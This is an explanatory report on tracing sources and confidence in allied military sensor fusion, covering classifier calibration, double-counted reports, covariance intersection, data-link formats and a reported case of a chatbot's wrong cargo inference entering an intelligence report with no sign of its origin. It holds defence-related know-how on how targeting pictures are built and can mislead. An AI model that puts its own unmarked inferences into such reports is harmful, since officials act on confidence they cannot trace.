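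The earlier steps have fairly clear inputs. A classifier takes an image and produces a label, so a record that names the image and the classifier's version is enough to trace the label. A language model, however, may take forty reports and produce one paragraph. A record listing all forty as sources would be correct but nearly useless, because a reader who doubts one sentence would have to search them all.

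The remedy is to link each sentence to the records that support it. The model can attach record identifiers as it writes, or separate software can match each finished sentence to the most similar record. The second method can find support for a sentence that the model invented. This may be enough for an officer who only wants to know whether the claim has a basis, but it would mislead an investigator trying to find out how the model went wrong.

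Ordinary software can check part of the result by looking up whether each identifier exists and following the PROV graph to see whether two citations lead to the same observation. Suppose the model writes "Two sources report an armed boat" and cites B and C. Both reports exist and contain the claim, but the graph shows that they come from the same observation.

It is harder to check whether the report supports the sentence. A sentence that calls the boat armed might cite a report that called it possibly armed. Someone has to compare the wording, and a second language model given this task can make the same mistake. Testers need to measure both the share of sentences that the cited records fully support and the share of citations that support their sentence. A model that cites every report after every sentence could do well on the first measure but would do badly on the second.

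Even when most sentences are supported, many summaries can contain one that isn't. If the cited records fully support 90% of sentences and errors are independent, only about 59% of five-sentence summaries (0.9⁵) will have every sentence supported. Results on news articles or medical questions would also be a weak guide to terse military reports full of abbreviations and coordinates, so a programme should measure the rate of supported sentences on its own material. A supported sentence can still be false, because if B's classifier was wrong about the weapon, a summary that cites it correctly will repeat the error.

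### The Chinese ship report

In spring 2026, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot's wrong conclusion entered an intelligence report with no visible record of its origin. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies entirely on anonymous sources, and the other accounts relay it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, responded to CNN's request for comment.

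The analyst used AI twice, first to interpret reporting on the ship's manifest together with intercepts and open sources, and then to format the result. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that the chatbot may have been a commercial or a government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information on which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. TechRadar's headline also shows how a claim can change between a source and a summary. CNN described components of a nuclear weapons programme, but the headline said "nuclear arms on board".

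In a PROV graph, the report would derive from the chatbot's answer, and the answer from the manifest reporting, the intercepts and the open sources. If the report had listed only the original sources, readers would have assumed that the intercepts identified the cargo, when the chatbot had inferred it. The fields for processing step and software version would have shown this, and so would a link from the sentence about the cargo to the exact passage behind it.

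That might not have stopped the preparations, since an official in a hurry can ignore a line that names a chatbot. But officials reportedly called off the operation soon after they learned how the analyst had produced the report, which suggests the information would have mattered to them earlier. Officials also told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Without such rules, each analyst decides whether to mention the chatbot.

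### How much to keep and how much to send

Text records are small, but sending them often can overload a weak link. Suppose a record like the one in the table takes 300 bytes, and a headquarters receives updates on 100 tracks every second. Sending the full record with every update would take 240 kilobits per second, which an office network could carry easily but a narrow radio link could not. Most of the record stays the same between updates, so the sender can transmit it once and afterwards send only a 16-byte identifier, which reduces the load to about 13 kilobits per second. However, a receiver that misses the first transmission, which is most likely to happen under jamming, cannot look up the identifier.

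The records take less storage than the images behind them. The full records in this example would fill about 2.6 gigabytes a day. A single video stream at two megabits per second would fill about 22 gigabytes a day, and the headquarters may have dozens of streams. A programme could reasonably keep the records for many years and delete most of the video, as long as it keeps the images behind any label that influenced a decision. Minab is a reason to keep records for a long time, because the analyst's note was already six or seven years old when it was needed.

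Secrecy is harder to deal with because a precise record can reveal what kind of camera nation B has, where its aircraft was and how well its classifier works. B could replace these details with a meaningless identifier that stays the same in every copy. Nation A would then know that B's report and C's report share an origin without learning what the sensor was. If B issues a new identifier for each observation, outsiders can't use the identifiers to count its sensors, but A also can't tell that one camera keeps producing false alarms. Security labels, which determine who may see each field, can ease this conflict only where the allies have agreed on what to release.

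The most practical arrangement is probably to keep the full record with the nation that made the observation and to send a short one with the report. The short record needs the identifier, the time of observation, the owner and the last step that changed the content. An officer with one minute can use the short record, and an investigator can request the full one later if the owner has kept it and is willing to share it.

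However, someone has to choose what the short record omits, and a bad choice can make a report look stronger than it would with no record. In the case of the Chinese ship, a short record that correctly named signals intelligence but left out the chatbot would have given officials one more reason to board.

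## Working out how confident the combined picture should be

With a complete record of sources, software can count the observations behind a track. It must then calculate how strongly they support the claim that the boat is armed, and how precisely they locate it. This is easy to get wrong because several different quantities are called "confidence", and a designer may use one where the formula needs another.

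### Four quantities called confidence

| Quantity | Question it answers | Entry for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | How far off may the position be? | 28 m on each axis |
| Probability of identity | How likely is the label to be right? | 80% armed |
| Source reliability | How good has this source been so far? | B, "usually reliable" |
| Raw classifier score | How well does the image fit the label's pattern? | 0.9 |

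Reliability comes from the grading of intelligence reports. NATO staffs grade each report with a letter and a number, a system that British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War. The letter describes the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can yet judge. The number describes the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for "truth cannot be judged". The grading rules, reproduced by the researcher Valentina Dragos, reserve 5 for information that contradicts earlier reports or clearly conflicts with a target's established behaviour. A new report with nothing to compare it with gets a 6. Staff must also judge the source and the information independently, so a report from a reliable source can still be graded improbable. In practice, people tend to give matching grades such as B2 or C3, and the number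 then adds little to the letter.

Copied reports can inflate these grades. A report gets a 1 when another source confirms it, and C's copy of B's report looks like confirmation. An evaluator who doesn't know that C copied B could raise B's report from "possibly true" to "confirmed" even though nobody has looked at the boat again.

The letters also fit software badly, because an informant's grade reflects years of reports from the same person, whereas an update can change a classifier overnight. Version 4.2 of B's classifier might deserve a grade of B, but the next version might deserve an F until someone has tested it. Fusion tools calculate with probabilities, so they can't use a letter until someone has measured how often sources with that grade are right.

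### Why a score is not a probability

A classifier's final step usually converts its internal outputs into scores that add up to one across the possible labels, even when the picture shows something that fits none of them, such as a cloud. Training rewards high scores on the right label, and it can keep pushing scores towards one after the classifier has stopped getting more labels right. The scores also depend on the mix of training pictures, so if half the boats in them were armed, the scores for "armed" will probably be too high in waters where only a fifth are.

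Testers check a classifier's confidence scores by collecting contacts whose identity they know, grouping them by score, and counting how many labels in each group are right. Suppose a classifier gives 200 contacts a score of 90% and labels 140 of them correctly. Its accuracy at that score is 70%, so it makes three errors in ten where an operator who reads "90%" expects one. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, since a classifier that was right 90% of the time would almost never label fewer than 165 of the 200 correctly. With this many contacts, the true accuracy at that score is probably between 64% and 76%.

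ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, set out three common measures of calibration. In each, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- The calibration gap is the average of p − y. For the 200 contacts it is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, and the plus sign means overconfidence. Overconfidence in one group of contacts can hide underconfidence in another.
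- Expected calibration error avoids that by taking the size of the gap in each group, ignoring its sign, and averaging over the groups by size. The result depends on how many groups the tester chooses.
- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. On average, it is lowest for a forecaster who reports what they actually believe.

For the 200 contacts, the Brier score is (140 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.25. Marking every contact 50% would also give 0.25, so the overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of the classifier's accuracy. Marking them all 70% would give 0.21.

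The simplest correction is to display 70% wherever the classifier gives 90%. Temperature scaling adjusts all the scores in this way by dividing the classifier's internal outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to percentages. With two possible labels, a temperature of 2.6 turns 90% into 70% and 99% into 85%. Engineers choose the temperature using pictures they kept out of training. The adjusted scores better reflect how often the classifier is right, but they are no better at separating armed boats from unarmed ones, because with two labels their order stays the same.

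A conformal procedure gives a set of possible labels, such as "armed boat or fishing boat", without changing the score. Engineers size the sets so that they contain the right label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Both corrections assume that new images resemble the ones used to fit them, but an enemy has a strong incentive to make the new images different.

Calibration is also not enough on its own. If 20% of the boats in an area are armed, a classifier that gives every boat a 20% chance of being armed is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an operator tell which boats are armed.

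### How likely the boat is to be armed

Suppose 20% of the boats in these waters are armed. Each sensor reports "armed" for 80% of armed boats and, wrongly, for 20% of unarmed ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this boat is armed, and the calculation is easiest to follow by counting boats.

Suppose 125 of 625 boats are armed, and the helicopter crew is right 80% of the time. The crew would report 100 of the armed boats as armed, along with 100 of the 500 unarmed ones. After one report that a boat is armed, the probability that it is armed is therefore 50%. This is lower than the crew's 80% accuracy because unarmed boats are four times as common as armed ones.

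B's aircraft now looks at the same 200 boats. It reports "armed" for 80 of the 100 that are armed and 20 of the 100 that aren't, so 80% of the boats it reports as armed are armed. If the tool counts C's copy as a third observation, it applies the same rates again to those 80 armed and 20 unarmed boats. That leaves 64 armed and 4 unarmed, which raises the figure to 94%.

Double counting has cut the estimated chance that the boat is harmless from one in five to about one in seventeen, with no new information. If the rules of an operation set a 90% threshold for some action, adding the copy would be enough to meet it.

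A report can also fall between a copy and a fully independent report. Suppose C's vessel films the boat with its own camera but runs the same classifier as B, and half the time it repeats B's answer, right or wrong. C would then report "armed" for 90% of the remaining armed boats and 60% of the remaining unarmed ones, so this third "armed" report would raise the probability that the boat is armed from 80% to 86%. The figure of one half is invented, and a programme would have to measure the real one by showing both systems the same boats.

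The starting figure matters just as much. If only 5% of boats in the area are armed, two independent reports raise the probability to 46%; if half are armed, the same reports raise it to 94%. The tool should therefore record who supplied the 20% and when, since an operator may know that conditions have changed. The sensor's error rates account for source reliability. If B's classifier reported "armed" for 60% of armed boats and 40% of unarmed ones, its report would raise the crew's 50% only to 60%.

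### Combining positions that may share an origin

Suppose the helicopter and B's aircraft both have the boat in view at once, from directions at right angles. Cameras usually measure the direction to an object well and its distance poorly. The helicopter, looking north, has an error variance of 10,000 square metres north to south and 400 east to west, which correspond to standard errors of 100 m and 20 m. B's aircraft, looking west, has the reverse.

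If the errors are independent, the tool can add the inverse variances. On each axis, 1/10,000 + 1/400 = 0.0026, and inverting the sum gives a variance of 385 square metres, or a standard error of about 20 m.

But the errors may have a common cause. Both platforms might rely on the same faulty navigation signal, or B's system might have started its track from the helicopter's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists shared maps, shared starting estimates and data streams that already contain each other's measurements among the usual causes of shared errors, and warns that treating such streams as independent produces overconfident results. Graf (2026) writes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that the independence assumption routinely fails in groups of cooperating machines.

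Covariance intersection combines the estimates without that assumption. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published it in 1997, and it is the subject of a handbook chapter by Julier and Uhlmann, in *General Decentralized Data Fusion with Covariance Intersection*. The tool gives the estimates weights that add up to one:

P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹

P₁ and P₂ are the error covariances of the two estimates, P is that of the result, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the inverse variance on each axis is 0.5 × 0.0026 = 0.0013. Inverting this gives a variance of 769 square metres, or a standard error of about 28 m. The fused position is the same as before, but the stated error is larger.

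In return, covariance intersection guarantees the tool a conservative estimate, which *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* defines as one whose computed error is never smaller than the actual error. The guarantee holds however strongly the two estimates depend on each other and, according to *State Estimation* (2026), for any choice of w. The boat example needs the extra margin because the true error can reach 28 m along a diagonal if the two platforms' errors are correlated in the worst possible way.

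If a headquarters combines B's track with C's unrecognised copy of it, covariance intersection correctly leaves B's errors unchanged. The independent method would shrink B's 20 m error to 14 m and its 100 m error to 71 m.

### What caution costs

If the helicopter's and B's errors really are independent, covariance intersection makes the crew search twice the area it needs to. The waste grows with the number of platforms. Ten independent estimates of a boat's position, each with a standard error of 100 m, could be combined into one with a standard error of about 32 m, but covariance intersection would still give 100 m. *State Estimation* explains that the method treats all its inputs as totally correlated and cannot exploit independent information. An operator who keeps finding boats near the centre of a large error ellipse may well start ignoring the ellipse.

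Researchers have disagreed about how much of this conservatism is avoidable. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which the bound is very conservative, and proposes a rule based on one worst-case correlation. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that covariance intersection is the best possible bound for two estimates with completely unknown correlation. These results seem compatible, because the proof concerns methods that must hold for every correlation, and that requirement makes the bound conservative. Reinhardt and colleagues also found a counterexample to covariance intersection being optimal for three or more estimates, so better bounds can exist for a picture with many contributors.

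A tool can combine estimates better when it has more information about their sources. If provenance records show that two estimates share no information, the tool can combine them as independent. Julier and Uhlmann's chapter includes a way to add information known to be independent, which might suit data from a helicopter's own sensor. Platforms can also send the difference between each new measurement and their prediction instead of a whole running estimate, since *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes these differences as closer to independent. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with no knowledge of the correlation between estimates as mature, and fusion with partial knowledge as active research. A tool would often have only partial knowledge when allied records arrive with some fields removed.

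Graf's method shows how much the confidence depends on each source. It finds the directions in which one sensor is more informative than another and gives each sensor's share of the information. In the boat example, the helicopter supplies 96% of the information about the east-west position, and B's aircraft supplies 96% of the information about the north-south position. An operator who knew this would also know that losing B's aircraft would make the north-south position much less certain. The shares are exact only if the errors are independent and their sizes are known, so they can't replace covariance intersection where the sources may overlap.

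*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (Ahmed and Frémont, 2026) describes a simulation similar to the boat example, in which three drones and an uncrewed surface vessel looked for five floating containers. Each drone ran its own tracker and sent only a position and its covariance, and the vessel combined them by covariance intersection. The median error of the fused positions was 3.5 m. A fault-tolerant variant of the method gave slightly smaller error estimates, but its actual errors were larger, with a root-mean-square error of 4.7 m compared with 4.1 m for the original method.

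The stated errors in both versions look much too small. Ahmed and Frémont give the average logarithm of the covariance's determinant as −5.7, which corresponds to a typical standard error of about 0.4 m per axis if the covariance is in square metres. The actual errors were several times larger. Covariance intersection protects against unknown correlations between estimates, but it assumes that each input's stated error is realistic. If every drone misjudges distance in the same way, the fused result will be wrong and still look precise. The experiment also included no comparison with fusion that assumes independence, so it doesn't measure how much the caution helped.

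### How quickly a position goes out of date

At 30 knots, a boat covers about 15 m a second, so it can travel the 28 m of the fused error in less than two seconds. It could have moved 620 m in the 40 seconds since the crew's sighting and 2.8 km in the three minutes since B's observation. After ten minutes, it could be up to 9.3 km away, anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres.

A tracker's prediction narrows this down, but its designer has to judge how much turning to allow for. If the allowance is set for cargo ships, the tracker will show a speedboat in the wrong place soon after it turns, with a small ellipse that indicates high confidence.

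The label seems to go out of date more slowly, since a boat with a mounted gun will probably still have it in ten minutes. But the tool may no longer be able to identify that boat. Suppose five indistinguishable boats are now inside the circle. Each has a one-in-five chance of being the original, which has an 80% probability of being armed, and a four-in-five chance of being another boat, with the usual 20% probability. Each boat's probability of being armed is therefore 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. A tool that attaches the old 80% to the nearest boat greatly overstates the probability that it is armed, even though every earlier step was correct.

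### Camouflage, decoys, new scenes and drift

All of these calculations use error rates measured earlier, under particular conditions that an opponent can deliberately change. Suppose fishing crews start mounting dummy guns, and the sensors report "armed" for 60% of unarmed boats instead of 20%. Two "armed" reports then support only a 31% probability that the boat is armed, but the tool will continue to show 80% until someone updates the error rate.

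Camouflage does the opposite by hiding real targets, which is harder to notice because a missed boat has no symbol or score. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's experience, not a controlled test, but a lower detection rate makes an empty image weaker evidence that no boat is there. If there is a 50% chance that a boat is in an area and the sensor detects 80% of boats, an empty image lowers that chance to 17%. If camouflage cuts the detection rate to 40%, an empty image lowers it only to 38%.

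Calibration can also fail without deception. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force program that did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. With a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. His figures were approximate and the underlying test data aren't public, so the case illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is. Pictures of an adversary's missiles from every angle are scarce, which limits the obvious remedy of collecting more. Researchers increasingly generate artificial ones, but these can only be as good as the maker's knowledge of the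 real object.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven have a similar limitation. Military Times repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These figures are too old to describe the present system. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says Maven's accuracy has improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no numbers. No newer measured figure appears to be public. The gap between good and bad weather is probably the more lasting lesson, because a tool calibrated on the average of both would be overconfident when visibility is poor. Testers should calibrate separately for haze, darkness and rough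 water.

Some systems also try to detect unfamiliar input. They compare an image's internal features with those of the training images, or run several classifiers and look for disagreement, and flag the image when the difference is large. This could plausibly catch a change as great as the Air Force's new viewing angle. It can't identify the object, and it is weak against a good decoy, which an opponent designs to look familiar. It can also raise many false alarms. If 20 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only 18 of its 67 flags will be correct. An operator who checks each flag will find nothing unusual about three times in four, and may stop checking.

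Drift happens more slowly, as fishing crews buy new boats, the season changes the light and salt builds up on a lens, and no single image looks unusual. The only reliable way to notice it is to keep comparing claims with outcomes. For positions, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends monitoring a statistic called the normalized innovation squared. The tracker squares the distance between each predicted and measured position and divides it by the expected variance. On one axis, the average should be about one. If it stays near two, the tracker's model omits a shared source or a timing error, or understates the sensor's noise. This check doesn't require the boat's true position, so it can run during operations.

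Someone has to establish whether the labels are correct. CSIS notes that Maven's interface lets users validate labels its AI systems have assigned, and a programme could keep those judgements to test calibration continuously. They would be imperfect, since a user looking at the same blurred image can make the same mistake as the classifier. A sample of boats that a patrol later inspected would be smaller but would provide much better evidence.

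### When a language model states its confidence

According to Military Times, Maven has used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance. A staff officer can ask such a model how sure it is and get a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this answer is just more generated text. The paper says a model learns from its training text how people sound when they are sure, but not how often those people are correct, and that even a self-assessment that works on familiar material gets worse on unfamiliar material. The paper advocates a different kind of model, but its description of the problem agrees with the experiments.

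ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability for every answer. Guessing at random and admitting it would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the admitted guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time. Accuracy was a poor guide, since the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

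The best results roughly matched those of the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. This is encouraging, and it shows that language models can judge their own confidence on at least some questions. But the questions covered topics such as arithmetic and the wording of novels. None required a model to weigh three reports of different age and quality, two of them from the same camera. The companies have also released newer models since the test.

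Small models matter more for equipment that must run aboard a vehicle without a data link. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters whose stated confidence is near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. Because this figure hardly ever changes, an operator can learn almost nothing from it about whether a given answer is right.

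Two studies suggest that language models contain better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but this signal was almost unrelated to the confidence they expressed. Adjusting the models' internal activity to align the two reduced the calibration error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components in two models and improved calibration by intervening on them. Both methods require access to a model's internals, which a military customer may not have with a commercial product, and neither has been shown to work on intelligence reports.

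For now, a language model that summarises the boat's track should copy the 80% from the fusion software, along with the time of the newest observation, and add no estimate of its own. Ordinary software can then check that the number in the summary matches the one in the track.

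## Passing sources and confidence between allied systems

Even if nation B keeps a perfect record of its sighting and states a well-tested confidence, nation A's officer may receive neither. A system can send only what the message format has room for, and developers often make it fill in only the required fields. A buyer should therefore ask whether each format preserves the source, the derivation (which earlier reports this one came from), the time of observation, the position error, and the confidence in the identity.

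### Link 16 and track quality

NATO aircraft, ships and ground units share much of their tactical picture over Link 16, a jam-resistant radio data link. The standard that defines its messages, MIL-STD-6016, is not public. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016*, an unofficial reconstruction from open sources, lists the J3 series among the messages that report tracks in the air, at sea, on land and in space. Each platform turns its own detections into a track, then sends the track's number, position and movement, with an identity category such as "neutral" or "suspect".

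A track also has a track quality, a grade from 0 to 15 for how accurately the reporting unit knows the object's position. The top grade requires an accuracy better than 50 feet, or about 15 m. The grade takes no account of the object's label, so the track of a fishing boat followed by a good radar gets a high grade even if somebody labelled the boat "suspect" for a poor reason. An operator could easily mistake the grade for an overall mark. It also doesn't show which sensors contributed, and because it is a single number, it can't distinguish a round error from a long thin one, such as the camera errors in the boat example.

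To keep duplicates off the network, one unit at a time has reporting responsibility for a track, normally the unit with the best position data. If the helicopter's system and B's both match their tracks to the same boat, only one of them transmits the track. This prevents some double counting, but Nation A's officer sees the same single symbol whether one platform or two detected the boat.

### When weak detections stay behind

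A platform that shares only tracks has to decide on its own which detections are good enough to become tracks. Suppose three platforms search a stretch of sea divided into patches, and one patch in ten holds a boat. Each sensor picks up a faint echo from 60% of the patches with a boat and 20% of the empty ones. One echo raises the probability of a boat from 10% to 25%, two independent echoes raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 75%. If every platform withholds detections below 50%, a patch that gave all three an echo will look empty on the shared picture.

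If each sensor sent every echo, three-quarters of its weak reports would be false, because in 1,000 patches it would pick up 60 echoes from boats and 180 from empty water. The false reports would use link capacity and clutter any display that didn't combine the sensors' reports first. Errors in the sensors' relative positions must also be small, or one sensor will place its echo in the next patch.

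The US Navy accepts these drawbacks for air defence in its Cooperative Engagement Capability. *From NTDS to JADC2* (2026), a blog article and not a strong source, says the system distributes unfiltered radar measurements instead of processed tracks and precisely aligns the ships' coordinate frames. The article credits this design with solving the problem of double tracks in an earlier naval system. Provenance is also simpler because each measurement comes from one radar at one moment. But the success the article describes was in a battle group with GPS and a line of sight between its members. A coalition spread over a wide area under jamming may have neither.

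### A SAPIENT detection report, field by field

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, developed SAPIENT, a format for connecting sensors from different makers. Dstl's *SAPIENT Proto Files* describe a network in which each sensor node processes its own data and sends the result, without the raw data, to a fusion node that can send tasks back. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the specification as BSI Flex 335, which took effect on 31 May 2023. The specification is not a British Standard, and BSI expects its content to keep changing.

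The detection report is the most important message here. Dstl's *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, version 7, requires only three of the 18 fields in the report's body. The header adds a time and a sender. A programme should check the current edition of BSI Flex 335 for changes to these fields.

| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Yes | Time the node sent the message; identifier of the sending node |
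| Report and object identifiers | Yes | Unique codes for this message and for the detected object |
| Location | Yes | Coordinates, or range and bearing; error figures are optional |
| Detection confidence | No | Probability, from 0 to 1, that the object is real |
| Classification | No | Possible types of object, each with an optional probability |
| Behaviour | No | Possible activities, each with an optional probability |
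| Associated files | No | Links to images or other media |
| Associated detections | No | For a fused detection, the detections that went into it |
| Derived detections | No | Fused detections that use this one |

The remaining optional fields mostly describe the object, for example its colour, velocity and predicted position. One field can mark the object as lost.

Having separate fields for detection and classification is a strength because B's system can report a 99% chance that something is there and a 70% chance that it is an armed boat, provided the shared list of object types includes armed boats. When a node joins the network, it can declare whether it will give a confidence for every class or only for the most likely one. If B's system gives only the most likely one, nation A would learn that "armed" got 70% but not whether most of the other 30% belongs to "fishing boat".

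Dstl defines these figures as probabilities, but a supplier could enter raw classifier scores instead, and the message would look the same. A node can declare performance values for its classes when it registers. These values are also optional, so a buyer would do well to require them.

Position errors can lose some of their shape because the format states location errors separately for each axis. This works for the helicopter's error of 100 m by 20 m when the helicopter looks due north. If it looked north-east, the same error would lie diagonally and come to 72 m on each axis. A receiver with only those two figures would draw a circle 2.6 times the area of the real ellipse. The format also allows reporting by range and bearing, which should avoid this problem if the errors are also given in range and bearing.

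The time field is a bigger problem for the boat. It holds the time of the message, and the detection report has no separate field for the time of the observation. The difference hardly matters for a camera that reports at once, but C's copy would show the time 18:09:40, 2 minutes and 40 seconds after B's camera recorded the image.

SAPIENT partly addresses the problem of weak detections. The fusion node can instruct a sensor to lower its detection threshold, so faint echoes need to cross the link only when requested. Nodes can also report their field of view, any regions they cannot see, and conditions such as rain that degrade their performance. When a sensor reports no detections, the receiver needs this information to determine whether the sensor was observing the area.

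### From trials to a NATO standard

There is good evidence that SAPIENT can connect equipment from many makers. Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* (2026) reports that SAPIENT linked more than 70 systems in earlier NATO trials, and that some connections worked as soon as engineers plugged the system in. NATO used it again in August 2026 at Baltic Trust, an exercise in Latvia where 650 people from 24 nations tested defences against drones. Radars, jammers and command systems that normally cannot work together exchanged data, and a software engineer from a NATO agency said participants could now complete a full task cycle in one go.

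*Ukraine took part in NATO drills in Latvia* (2026), which relays a statement by Ukraine's General Staff, dates the exercise to 3–14 August and says it aimed to assess how well different products could create a common picture. The Serbian outlet Kurir's *NATO ISPROBAO SPECIJALNO BRITANSKO ORUŽJE Saveznici iznenadili Ruse na istoku Evrope* (2026) adds that the exercise was the third phase of a NATO programme that had held similar tests in Romania, Finland and Latvia earlier in the year. One British system, BlackTalon, had to combine its own data with data from six other companies' sensors, and its maker says it succeeded.

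These accounts come from the organisers, the participating forces and a manufacturer, and mostly cover whether systems could connect. None gives the number of systems that filled in the optional fields, the accuracy of the stated confidences, or any sign of whether anyone tested if the fusion node would count a copied report twice. A sensor could pass a connection test by sending only an identifier and a location. The US Navy captain who leads the programme seems to recognise this limit, since Kurir quotes him as calling technical interoperability only a starting point.

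SAPIENT is not yet a NATO standard. Eurasia Review, citing the US Army, reports that it is going through a process that takes several years. That leaves time to make some of the optional fields mandatory, which will be harder once dozens of nations have bought equipment that leaves them blank.

### Video and tracking standards

STANAG 4609 is NATO's standard for digital video from aircraft and drones. Other standards, such as STANAG 4586 and 4817, cover control of the vehicles. STANAG 4609 helps traceability because it carries metadata inside the video stream. A frame can arrive with the time the camera recorded it, the identity of the platform, and the position and direction of the sensor. The Motion Imagery Standards Board, a US government body, publishes the detailed definitions openly.

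One of these documents, ST 0903, covers the marks that software places on moving objects in the video. It has fields for the detection algorithm's name and version and for each target's confidence level. An investigator who learned that version 4.2 of B's classifier was faulty could use the name and version fields to find every video it had marked. The metadata can also give the number of targets detected in a frame and the number reported, so a receiver can at least tell when the sender has left some out.

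If C's vessel relays B's stream intact, the copy includes the identity of B's platform and the time 18:07:00, and nation A can recognise it as a copy by comparing the two streams. That information is lost if C's system re-encodes the video without the metadata, or if an operator aboard sends a photograph of the screen. If the link is too weak for video, C will probably send a label and a position in some other format.

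Knogin, a software vendor, describes STANAG 4676 as NATO's track reporting standard and says its own product correlates Link 16 tracks with STANAG 4676 reports from other coalition sensors. Combining the two is useful, but it creates a new way to double count, because the same radar may feed both. Knogin doesn't list the standard's fields, so a programme should get the schema and check whether it requires each track to list the tracks and sensors it came from.

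### Sending the boat report through two formats

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that open descriptions of the format do not settle the answer.

| | Link 16 | SAPIENT | STANAG 4609 with ST 0903 | STANAG 4676 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reporting unit | Sending node | Platform and sensor | Unconfirmed |
| Derivation | Unconfirmed | Optional | Algorithm, optional | Unconfirmed |
| Time observed | Unconfirmed | No separate field | Yes, for each frame | Unconfirmed |
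| Position error | As a grade | Optional | Optional | Unconfirmed |
| Identity confidence | Unconfirmed; category only in open descriptions | Optional | Optional | Unconfirmed |
| Detailed fields public? | No | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |

Suppose B's aircraft is not on Link 16. It sends its report to C's vessel by another link, and C's crew enters the boat on Link 16 as their own track. Nation A receives a position, a track quality and the category "suspect", all from C. The officer cannot tell from those fields that B's camera made the observation. If B's original report also reaches nation A by another route, the tool is likely to treat the two as separate sightings. If B were also on Link 16, the systems would probably identify the two tracks as one boat and leave one unit to report it. That would remove the duplicate, but the officer still wouldn't learn how many platforms had seen the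 boat.

In SAPIENT, whether the receiver counts one observation or two depends on how C's system handles B's report. If it forwards B's message unchanged, the two messages have the same report identifier, and the fusion node can discard one. If it writes a new message and lists B's detection as an associated detection, the receiver can follow the link and count one observation. If it writes a new message and leaves that field blank, the message arrives with a new report identifier, a new object identifier, C's node as the sender and a later time. It is valid, but it looks like an independent and more recent sighting.

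C's engineers could justify leaving the associated detections field blank, because Dstl describes it as the list of detections behind a fused detection, and C's vessel fused nothing. The derived detections field wouldn't help either, because B would need a record of which detections others had derived from its report and would have to list them in a later message. That field is more useful for corrections, since it shows which fused detections need rechecking if B withdraws its report.

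The allies could close the gap without a new standard by agreeing that any relayed report must include the original report's 26-character identifier and observation time. They could test the agreement by sending one sighting by two routes and checking that nation A's tool counts one source. A security rule that makes B or C remove the identifier would defeat the agreement, so the allies need to settle this issue along with their rules on release.

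### Track numbers aboard USS Vincennes

People can lose track of which object a message describes even when the message arrives intact. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian small boats, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 as it climbed away from Bandar Abbas towards Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The warships in the area shared tracks over Link 11, an older data link with four-digit track numbers, and the airliner had two of these numbers within two minutes.

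The official inquiry (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*) reconstructed the sequence of events largely from the cruiser's data tapes. Times are in UTC.

- 06:47: *Vincennes* reports the airliner as track 4474.
- 06:48: The frigate *Sides* reports it as track 4131. The cruiser's system correctly matches the two, adopts 4131 and tells the network to drop 4474.
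- 06:51: HMS *Manchester* joins the network and uses 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east.
- 06:52: An operator on *Vincennes* selects 4474 for five seconds. It shows an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots.
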